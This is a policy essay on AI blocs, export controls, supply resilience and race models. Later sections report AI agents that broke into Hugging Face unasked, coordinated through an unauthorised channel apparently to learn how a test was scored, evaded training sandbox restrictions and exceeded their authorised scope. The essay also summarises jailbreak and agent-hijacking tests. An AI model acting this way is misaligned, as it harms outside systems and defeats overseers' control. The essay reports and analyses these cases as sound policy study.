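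Trade gives less protection when both hubs can fail from the same cause. If half of each hub's risk came from something that would stop both, such as a flaw in a machine they both use, the chance of losing all supply would be about 1 percent instead of 0.04 percent. Trade gives no protection if the hubs perform successive steps of the same job. When one makes chips and the other packages them, a failure at either stops all supply, and the chance of that is 3.96 percent.

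Governments may also restrict trade just when buyers most need it, as many did with exports of masks and other protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Data science approaches to confronting the COVID-19 pandemic* reviews a network model by Ye and colleagues, who found that these restrictions worsened shortages and that the shortages spread between countries faster than the disease.

### Evidence from past shocks

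The pandemic was a hard test for diversification because it closed workplaces in most countries at once. *Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2021) modelled the effect on 64 countries and attributed about a quarter of the average fall in output to international supply chains. Yet relying on domestic suppliers would not generally have softened the slump, because they were locked down too. Trade helped countries with strict lockdowns because their foreign suppliers could often keep working.

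Over longer periods, trade seems to have made incomes steadier. In *Diversification Through Trade*, Caselli, Koren and colleagues (2019) modelled 25 countries from 1972 to 2007 and estimated that incomes were 36 percent less volatile than they would have been if trade barriers had stayed at their early-1970s level. Trade can also lead countries to specialise, so that a bad year for one industry hurts them more. Specialisation increased volatility in just over half the countries, but the benefit of having customers and suppliers in several countries was on average eight times as large.

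This benefit requires that trading partners are not too unstable and do not all have bad years at the same time. In the model, producers can switch to the cheapest country as soon as a shock occurs, which a buyer of TSMC's best chips cannot do. The model also leaves out shocks to individual firms, which matter more if trade concentrates production in a few large firms.

The OECD's *Supply Chain Resilience Review* (2025) estimated that if governments pushed production back inside national borders, world trade would fall by more than 18 percent and world output by more than 5 percent. Output would also become less stable in over half of the economies studied. Individual OECD members would lose between 3.2 and 13.1 percent of GDP. According to Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns*, India and China would lose least, but no country would gain.

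An earlier OECD paper, *Efficiency and risks in global value chains in the context of COVID‑19*, explains why countries that buy at home usually lose stability. They suffer less from foreign shocks, but this benefit is usually smaller than the harm from being less able to cushion shocks through trade.

This is strong evidence against national self-sufficiency, but weaker evidence against a large allied bloc. Pax Silica's members could still buy from one another, so they would keep much of the insurance that foreign suppliers provide. The OECD also found that the number of products countries buy from a narrow range of suppliers was 50 percent higher in the early 2020s than in the late 1990s, and that China's contribution to heavy import concentration had risen from 5 to 30 percent. This is a real problem for blocs to address, and the OECD proposed finding additional suppliers, such as mineral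 producers in Latin America and Africa.

### How concentrated is advanced chipmaking?

Leading-edge chips come close to the single hub in the example. TSMC makes over 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the German broadcaster DW, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Capacity is less concentrated in the broader class of processors below 20 nanometres. In September 2025, the OECD counted monthly capacity of 1.55 million wafers in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips.)

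Losing Taiwan's chips would be extremely expensive. A confidential 2022 report by the US Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that American output would fall by 11 percent, according to Taiwan News. Chipmakers were asking Congress for subsidies that year, so they had reason to stress the danger. But Walters's *Losing Taiwan Semiconductor Would Devastate US Economy* cites another study that puts the damage above that of the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid lockdowns. Bloomberg's economists estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10 percent of world output, though their figure covers much more than chips.

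Losses this large can justify paying for factories elsewhere. If the United States had a 2 percent chance each year of losing 11 percent of its output, the average annual loss would be 0.22 percent, or about $66 billion in a $30 trillion economy. The 2 percent figure comes from the hub example and is not an estimate of the real risk. Factories that prevented a fifth of the loss would be worth about $13 billion a year. This is a reason to build more hubs, but not to stop trading with existing ones.

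So far the new factories have made more difference in the United States than in Japan or Europe. TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024, using a 4-nanometre process. Intel makes its newest processors in Arizona. It and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC therefore has competitors, although being first to market does not mean they can produce in volume. TSMC's first Japanese factory makes chips of 12 nanometres and larger, and the company planned similar products for its German factory, due to open in 2027, so neither suits the latest AI processors.

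The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the research firm TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of contract chip manufacturing at 7 nanometres and below to fall from 80 to 66 percent by 2026. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC still took a record 72.5 percent of the market among firms that only make chips for others in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan, although this figure includes its foreign factories and older types of chip. Its 3- and 5-nanometre lines were running at full capacity, so if an earthquake stopped some of them, the others could do little to make up the lost output.

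An Arizona factory would survive that earthquake, but it still depends on Taiwan. Haver Analytics argues that TSMC's foreign plants strengthen Taiwan's position, because the company keeps its leading research, pilot production and know-how there. Taiwan's advantage also extends to design, packaging and testing, with more than 300 companies involved, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. At first, the AI chips that TSMC made for Nvidia in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a failure in either place could have stopped their supply.

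### The Nexperia dispute

Shortages of simple chips can also cause large interruptions. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes basic components that control power in cars and electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia made wafers in Europe and sent many of them to its factory in Guangdong, in southern China, for finishing.

In September 2025, the Dutch government invoked powers to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) cites "serious governance shortcomings" that put Europe at risk of losing crucial technological knowledge. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech. In October, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory.

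Carmakers around the world ran short of chips within weeks. Honda had to halt some production abroad, which cost an estimated 150 billion yen (about $1 billion), according to Adnkronos' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025). China lifted the ban after Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch government gave up its powers over Nexperia in November, according to The Independent's *Dutch court hears arguments in Nexperia mismanagement case*.

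Nexperia stayed divided. Its Dutch headquarters stopped supplying wafers to the Chinese factory. Some customers, such as Bosch, began moving wafers from Europe to China, which was complicated and costly. Nexperia set aside €300 million to expand in Malaysia and the Philippines, aiming to make 90 percent of its output outside China by mid-2026, according to tportal's *Spor Europe i Kine pred prijelomnim trenutkom*.

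In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into Nexperia, having found signs that the company's director had changed strategy without internal consultation because of expected sanctions (The Independent, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*). By November, Nexperia was suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026), accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech was seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in a Chinese court, and its revenue had fallen 93 percent in the first nine months of the year (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026).

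Supporters of separation can argue that Europe should never have relied on one factory in China to finish so many of its chips. Defenders of integration can reply that the chips kept coming until governments intervened. The Dutch order was meant to make Europe more secure, but it set off the kind of shortage that resilience policies try to prevent. The order may still have been right if Europe would otherwise have lost the technology for good.

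Nexperia's expansion in Southeast Asia is a more useful model than either government's intervention because it gives the wafers another route to market. The expansion also doesn't follow bloc lines, since Malaysia belongs to the Chinese-initiated WAICO.

### When barriers stop a failure from spreading

The hub example assumes that a failure stays where it starts. In *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems*, Haldane and May (2011) studied banking, where failures can spread from one bank to another. They compared banks to species in an ecosystem and suggested that regulators could make banking more modular, with strong links within groups of banks and weak links between groups. The weak links would help contain a failure within one group, as firebreaks help contain a forest fire.

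This is the best theoretical argument for partial barriers between technology blocs, but it applies better to software than to goods. If a chip factory burns down, trade spreads the shortage across many buyers, so each loses less, and lets other factories replace some of the lost supply. Connections between computers offer no such benefit when a faulty program spreads, because they only carry the damage further.

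In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. China escaped most of the disruption because few organisations there used CrowdStrike. But Macs and Linux computers kept working in the United States too, so using a variety of operating systems could protect users without a barrier between countries.

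### Dependence on a few AI models

Haldane and May also warned that when banks diversify in the same way, they end up holding the same assets, so each seems safer but all can fail together. AI users run a similar risk if they rely on the same few models.

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to read scans, and any model has a 2 percent chance of a dangerous hidden flaw. If every hospital uses a different model, the chance that at least one hospital is affected is 87 percent, but all 100 will almost never be affected at once. If they share a model, the chance that all 100 are affected is 2 percent. On average two hospitals are affected either way, but with separate models doctors can compare results and discover the error, and patients can go elsewhere.

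A shared model can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can happen when competing employers adopt the same hiring algorithm. If the algorithm misjudges an able applicant at one company, it will do the same at the next.

Technology blocs would probably keep at least two families of models in use, but these may share flaws because developers on both sides learn from the same research and sometimes distil each other's models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found strings of text that made open-weight models ignore their safety training. The same strings often worked on commercial models from OpenAI and Google, though rarely on Anthropic's. Developers have since replaced all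 those models, so the success rates are out of date, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that separately trained models fail independently.

A closed bloc could also leave each user with fewer alternatives. A hospital that relies on an American online service can keep a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers as a backup. If its government bans Chinese models to prevent sabotage, the hospital loses that backup. Regulators could instead require hospitals, banks and power companies to keep a tested second model from an unrelated developer, which would provide some of the same variety without dividing the market.

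## Do separate blocs race harder and take more risks?

Two hostile blocs could endanger each other without attacking, if each rushed powerful AI systems into use before its engineers had learned to control them. Separation affects how far ahead the leader is and how much the follower minds the leader winning, and both help drive such a race.

### Lead and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

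Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore cuts corners when:

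s − Δ > s(1 − e), or, after rearranging, s > Δ/e

So the leader can choose safety of at most Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, and can choose complete safety once its lead is as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with 0.25 for waiting. At 0.4, undercutting and waiting are both worth 0.2 to the follower.

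| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |

Chip controls that doubled the American lead would make the race much safer if hostility stayed the same. If hostility also doubled, the controls would make the race no safer, and if the lead grew by only half while hostility doubled, they would make a disaster more likely. Nobody can measure either quantity on these scales, but the formula shows that supporters and opponents of separation need to argue about whether controls raise the lead by a larger proportion than they raise hostility. The follower's hostility is what matters, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader, so an American leader's safety depends on how much Beijing would mind an American victory.

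Separation could also change what the two sides know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams with random capabilities. The largest possible gap in capability between the teams equals what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
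|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Even so, hiding work from rivals would make the race worse at moderate enmity, because a leader that can't see how far ahead it is doesn't know that it could slow down without losing its lead. Each bloc would still know its own strength, so secrecy would move the race from the bottom row to the middle one.

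### When the follower gambles

A longer lead never hurts in that model, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds cases where it does. In this paper's model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A follower that catches up can therefore get the same performance more safely. In one illustration, deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge carries an 11 percent chance of disaster per attempt, compared with 1 percent for deploying one level below it.

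A simplified version shows when the follower gambles. Suppose a disaster would do it 100 units of harm, it will certainly lose if it waits, and its crude system has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster.

| Cost of losing | Chance that the crude system wins | Expected cost of deploying | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 31.7 | Wait |
| 80 | 20% | 66.2 | Deploy |
| 80 | 2% | 80.6 | Wait |

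The dangerous follower is the hostile one that still has a real chance of winning (the middle row). Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting the course. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

Export controls could therefore do the most harm if they only partly succeed. China might give up if controls left it hopelessly behind, but it would have a motive to gamble if they left it angry and only a few months behind. Its present position looks more like the second case. This result depends, however, on a crude system having some chance of winning outright, which may not be true of AI. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to engineer the gap between great powers. They note that lowering enmity never increases the risk in their model, whereas widening or narrowing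 the gap can.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if the winner's advantage is big enough, both sides race however bad the shared catastrophe would be. A country that expects its rival to deploy regardless faces the catastrophe either way, so holding back only gives up the chance to win.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption about the rival, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) It also argues that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain. On this view, a government that cuts off its rival's chips to win a race may help start one. There isn't enough evidence to choose between the two papers, because nobody knows how fast China would develop AI if it thought the United States was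 not trying to stay ahead.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, has made the best-known case that separation makes AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks an "extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

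Amodei thinks democracies can pace AI development because they lead China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants them to keep a lead "as large as possible", sell China no advanced chips, and stop smuggling and unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he also wants to restrict chipmaking equipment and prevent model theft. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeated that Washington should seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

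ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. If China kept its present speed, the United States could delay its progress by at most seven months before China caught up. That is less than Amodei's year or two.

However, China might also slow down if America did. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers save effort by distilling American models, copying techniques that have already worked and buying training data after its price has dropped. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. When American companies slow down, Chinese ones have fewer new models to learn from. If each month of American delay slowed China by half a month, American companies with a seven-month lead could delay for 14 months before China caught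 up.

This creates a difficulty for Amodei's plan that its supporters rarely mention. Stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead, giving the US more time to slow down. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China and would use up the lead faster.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that measuring the American lead in months understates it. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, he estimates that the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. It could then cut its research speed by nearly half without falling behind. Parrack would cap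 the compute used for research but let companies keep deploying AI in the economy and the armed forces. He also expects a slower pace to give laboratories time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise hand China much of the lead overnight.

Parrack's argument is the better one for chip controls, since they restrict compute, which is what he counts. It also makes a slowdown depend on those controls working. Estimates of compute vary, too. ChinaTalk cites a ratio of 16 to one between the top laboratories on each side, including the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

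### How developers have used their leads

A lead makes caution possible, but the leader may prefer to move faster and stay ahead. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is the most direct evidence so far.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September another agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, and OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks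 to months.

These decisions show that a leading developer can stop for weeks without losing its country's lead. They are poor evidence that a lead makes developers cautious, because each pause followed a failure, and a company with no lead might also have stopped after its agents broke into somebody else's computers. Parrack concludes that a steadier pace might have avoided the failures without taking longer overall.

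Anthropic claims more deliberate restraint. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is his account of his own company, and he concedes in the same essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development that applied equally to everyone would also tend to preserve Anthropic's position.

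Competition between American companies weakens the case for separation. In the race model, the leader has to worry about whoever is close behind, and Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI. If the formula is extended to a leader with two followers, the lower of the two limits on the leader's safety applies. An American follower that trails by 0.1 and has an enmity of 0.4 limits safety to 0.25, while a Chinese follower that trails by 0.3 and has an enmity of 0.8 would allow 0.375. Doubling the lead over China therefore would not raise the leader's safety. Chip controls can provide more time for safety only if American developers also agree, or their government orders them, not to use that time to race one another.

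Amodei's plan includes such coordination, but he says some forms of it would need government support. President Trump has rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists domestic competition and the pursuit of profit among the other obstacles, though it also reports that OpenAI put off selling shares this year while it worked on safety. Washington has thus adopted the plan's restraints on China more fully than its restraints on American companies.

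The controls that protect the lead may also shrink it over time, because they encourage Chinese firms to develop substitutes. Controls therefore provide more time for safety if the most dangerous period comes within two or three years than if it comes in fifteen.

Controls can also make a safety proposal look hostile. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. State media are not a reliable guide to Beijing's real fears, but the accusation is easy to make when a plan asks China to cooperate while denying it chips.

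A country could also trade its technological lead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A government that has already cut most technical ties has fewer safe discoveries to offer, because it must first lift its own restrictions.

### Sabotage as a brake

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to restrain a race. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI that could dominate it, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear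 mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

They advise governments to stabilise the standoff by making clear how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see enough to avoid false alarms. In terms of the race models, sabotage gives the follower an alternative to losing or deploying something unsafe. It also makes a long lead less valuable, because the follower can destroy part of it.

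Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A dangerous training run may look like an ordinary one from outside, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Sabotage might only delay a project by months and push it into better-protected buildings. A government that thought its rival was months from dominance, and wrongly believed a strike would stop it, could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. The problem is worse if AI gradually takes over AI research at several companies, as Amodei describes, because there may be no obvious moment to act.

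Separation affects this standoff in both directions. Rivals with few shared businesses lose less by attacking each other's data centres, but they also see less of what the other is doing. A company that rents compute to Chinese developers can observe roughly how much they use, and the American rule against such rentals pushes that work into places where American officials have to rely on spies. For mutual sabotage to work without accidents, the two blocs will need to know more about each other's projects than a clean separation would allow.

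### One race or several?

In all these arguments, AI is a race with one finishing line. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argued in 2026 that there is no single race. A country can lead in frontier models and trail in robotics, or build the best systems and adopt them slowly. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei. He asks which capabilities a lead must cover, how large it must be and how long it must last. He also asks how a small advantage in models turns into military domination when factories, energy and engineers matter too.

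If they are right, the race models exaggerate the danger, because a country that lost one contest could still compete in the others and would have less reason to gamble. The main exception would be AI that improved itself so quickly that a small lead in models soon became a large lead in everything. Amodei thinks this process has begun, while Bauschard replies that such a powerful system might not obey the country that built it.

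Governments' beliefs matter as much here as the facts. In the models, enmity is the follower's estimate of how bad losing would be, and American leaders influence that estimate when they describe AI as a prize that only one country can win. A Chinese official who took Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" literally would have good reason to deploy an unsafe system rather than come second.

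## Can dangerous capabilities be kept inside one bloc?

A technological lead gives a bloc time to work on safety only while its rival cannot obtain the leader's work. Separation protects a bloc only if the capabilities it withholds do not reach its rival and the rival's accidents do not spread beyond the rival. Barriers delay the spread of AI software by months and of advanced hardware by years, but they do little to contain accidents.

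### How capabilities cross borders

The simplest way for a dangerous capability to leave a bloc is for a developer to publish a model's weights. The developer then permanently loses the power to monitor users, block them or withdraw the model, as the British government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The only strong barrier is therefore a decision not to publish. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025.

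Keeping the weights secret does not prevent distillation. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which favours restrictions on Chinese models, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much this helped. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that distillation saves Chinese developers at most seven months. American companies can slow distillation by checking who their customers are and limiting heavy use, and the Treasury has threatened sanctions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. If American models refuse most hacking requests, a model distilled from them would have few examples to learn from.

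Published research gives rivals methods rather than finished models. Leading American companies now keep many of their methods secret, which slows this kind of learning, but Chinese developers also have long experience. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for the strength of Z.ai's latest model is that the company is very good at its work. The first GLM model came out of Tsinghua University in March 2021, well before ChatGPT.

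People carry knowledge that papers leave out, and visa rules and employment contracts can slow them from moving. But Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Tighter American visa rules could not have kept those researchers' skills out of China, and such rules might send home other researchers who would have stayed in the United States.

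Theft is the only route that could close the gap overnight, though the public evidence mostly concerns other secrets. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology while secretly working with Chinese firms. Only security inside the companies can slow such theft.

Smuggled chips let a rival train its own models. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor or major source of China's supply. Customs checks and licences slow smuggling, and the chip tracking that Congress is considering would make it harder.

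Chinese developers have also rented computing power abroad. Kratsios said that Moonshot used clusters in Thailand and also obtained advanced chips directly. The American rule of November 2026 is the main barrier, but it is too new to judge its effect.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their lag behind closed American models gives a rough idea of how long a frontier capability stays exclusive.

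In May 2026, Epoch AI measured this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best available model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. This method favours open models, because it counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in just 5 percent of statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months.

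AISI tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models four months older, and as well on the network attack as closed models just under seven months older. Open models had trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was the leading open model by October and trailed closed models by six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index.

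| Tester and date (2026) | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open model on a general index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6–7 months |

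The longer estimates may be more accurate for general ability. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but CAISI included private tests, which developers cannot tune their models to pass. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the true frontier is further ahead than these comparisons show.

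Averages can hide a longer lag in the most dangerous skills. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's own program on the target, while the best closed models achieved it for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

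By the autumn, that gap offered limited reassurance. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click from the victim. The two tests used different browsers, so they do not measure progress precisely, but by then anyone could download a model able to do serious work of this kind.

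### Why a delay is not containment

A barrier contains a capability if the rival cannot get it while the barrier is in place. If the rival gets it during that time, but later than it otherwise would have, the barrier has only delayed it. All the lags in the table are delays, however long the policy lasts. If stricter controls doubled a six-month lag and stayed in force for five years, each new capability would reach the rival twelve months after its release. By the end of the policy, the rival would have everything the leader had released in the first four years.

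The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders can use it. The table shows how long people would be exposed if defenders began work when the closed model appeared and attackers got an equivalent open one after the lag.

| Time defenders need | Exposure with a 6-month lag | Exposure with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | None |
| 9 months | 3 months | None |
| 36 months | 30 months | 24 months |

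Doubling the lag matters most in the middle row. A software company that can fix a flaw in four months is safe with either lag, while a hospital system that needs three years to replace its old computers stays exposed for at least two years. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but that time helps only if they get access to the closed models and act on what they learn.

Delay matters more if AI progress is about to speed up sharply, as Amodei fears, because a six-month lead could then be decisive.

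### How well do Chinese models resist misuse?

If rivals can copy most capabilities within months, the safeguards on their copies matter to everyone. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

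CAISI also tried to divert agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, with malicious instructions. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey. In the simulation, the diverted agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that the testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves instead of using the company's online service. The tests therefore did not measure any protection that the service might add.

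The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates", a conclusion in which his department has an interest. But Chinese researchers have reported similar weaknesses. Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models* reports that DeepSeek, in its own evaluation published in Nature, found open models such as its R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs essay, reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. In a framework issued that September, the Chinese government also warned that open models make misuse easier to spread.

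The newer results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model with 30 malicious hacking requests and the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. However, an automated attacker that kept adapting its approach succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against closed American models, and GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than those models did. It also refused none of ten tasks with no openly criminal purpose that involved building a working software attack. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

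In the GLM-5.2 test, the American models ran with their developers' extra filters, while the Chinese models ran without added filters, as they would on a user's own computers. The comparison therefore shows what users get, but is a poor guide to which country's developers train their models more carefully. Someone determined to misuse an open model can remove its refusals altogether, whichever country it comes from. Better safety training in China would therefore mostly protect businesses that install Chinese models and potential victims of casual criminals.

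### Accidents and attacks across blocs

A bloc can protect itself from some of these weaknesses by keeping rival models out of its own hospitals, ministries and power companies, where they could leak passwords. But a ban at home does not stop attacks from outside. Caixin Global points out that governments have divided the internet on the surface, as China did with its Great Firewall, but have left the underlying networks connected because a network becomes more valuable as it reaches more people. Criminals and runaway agents can use the same connections.

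The most serious accidents of 2026 began with American systems. The July attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

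Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An American company used a Chinese model against American agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says tools like these can stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, also quoted there, thinks he is overstating this, because attackers can change tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most victims.

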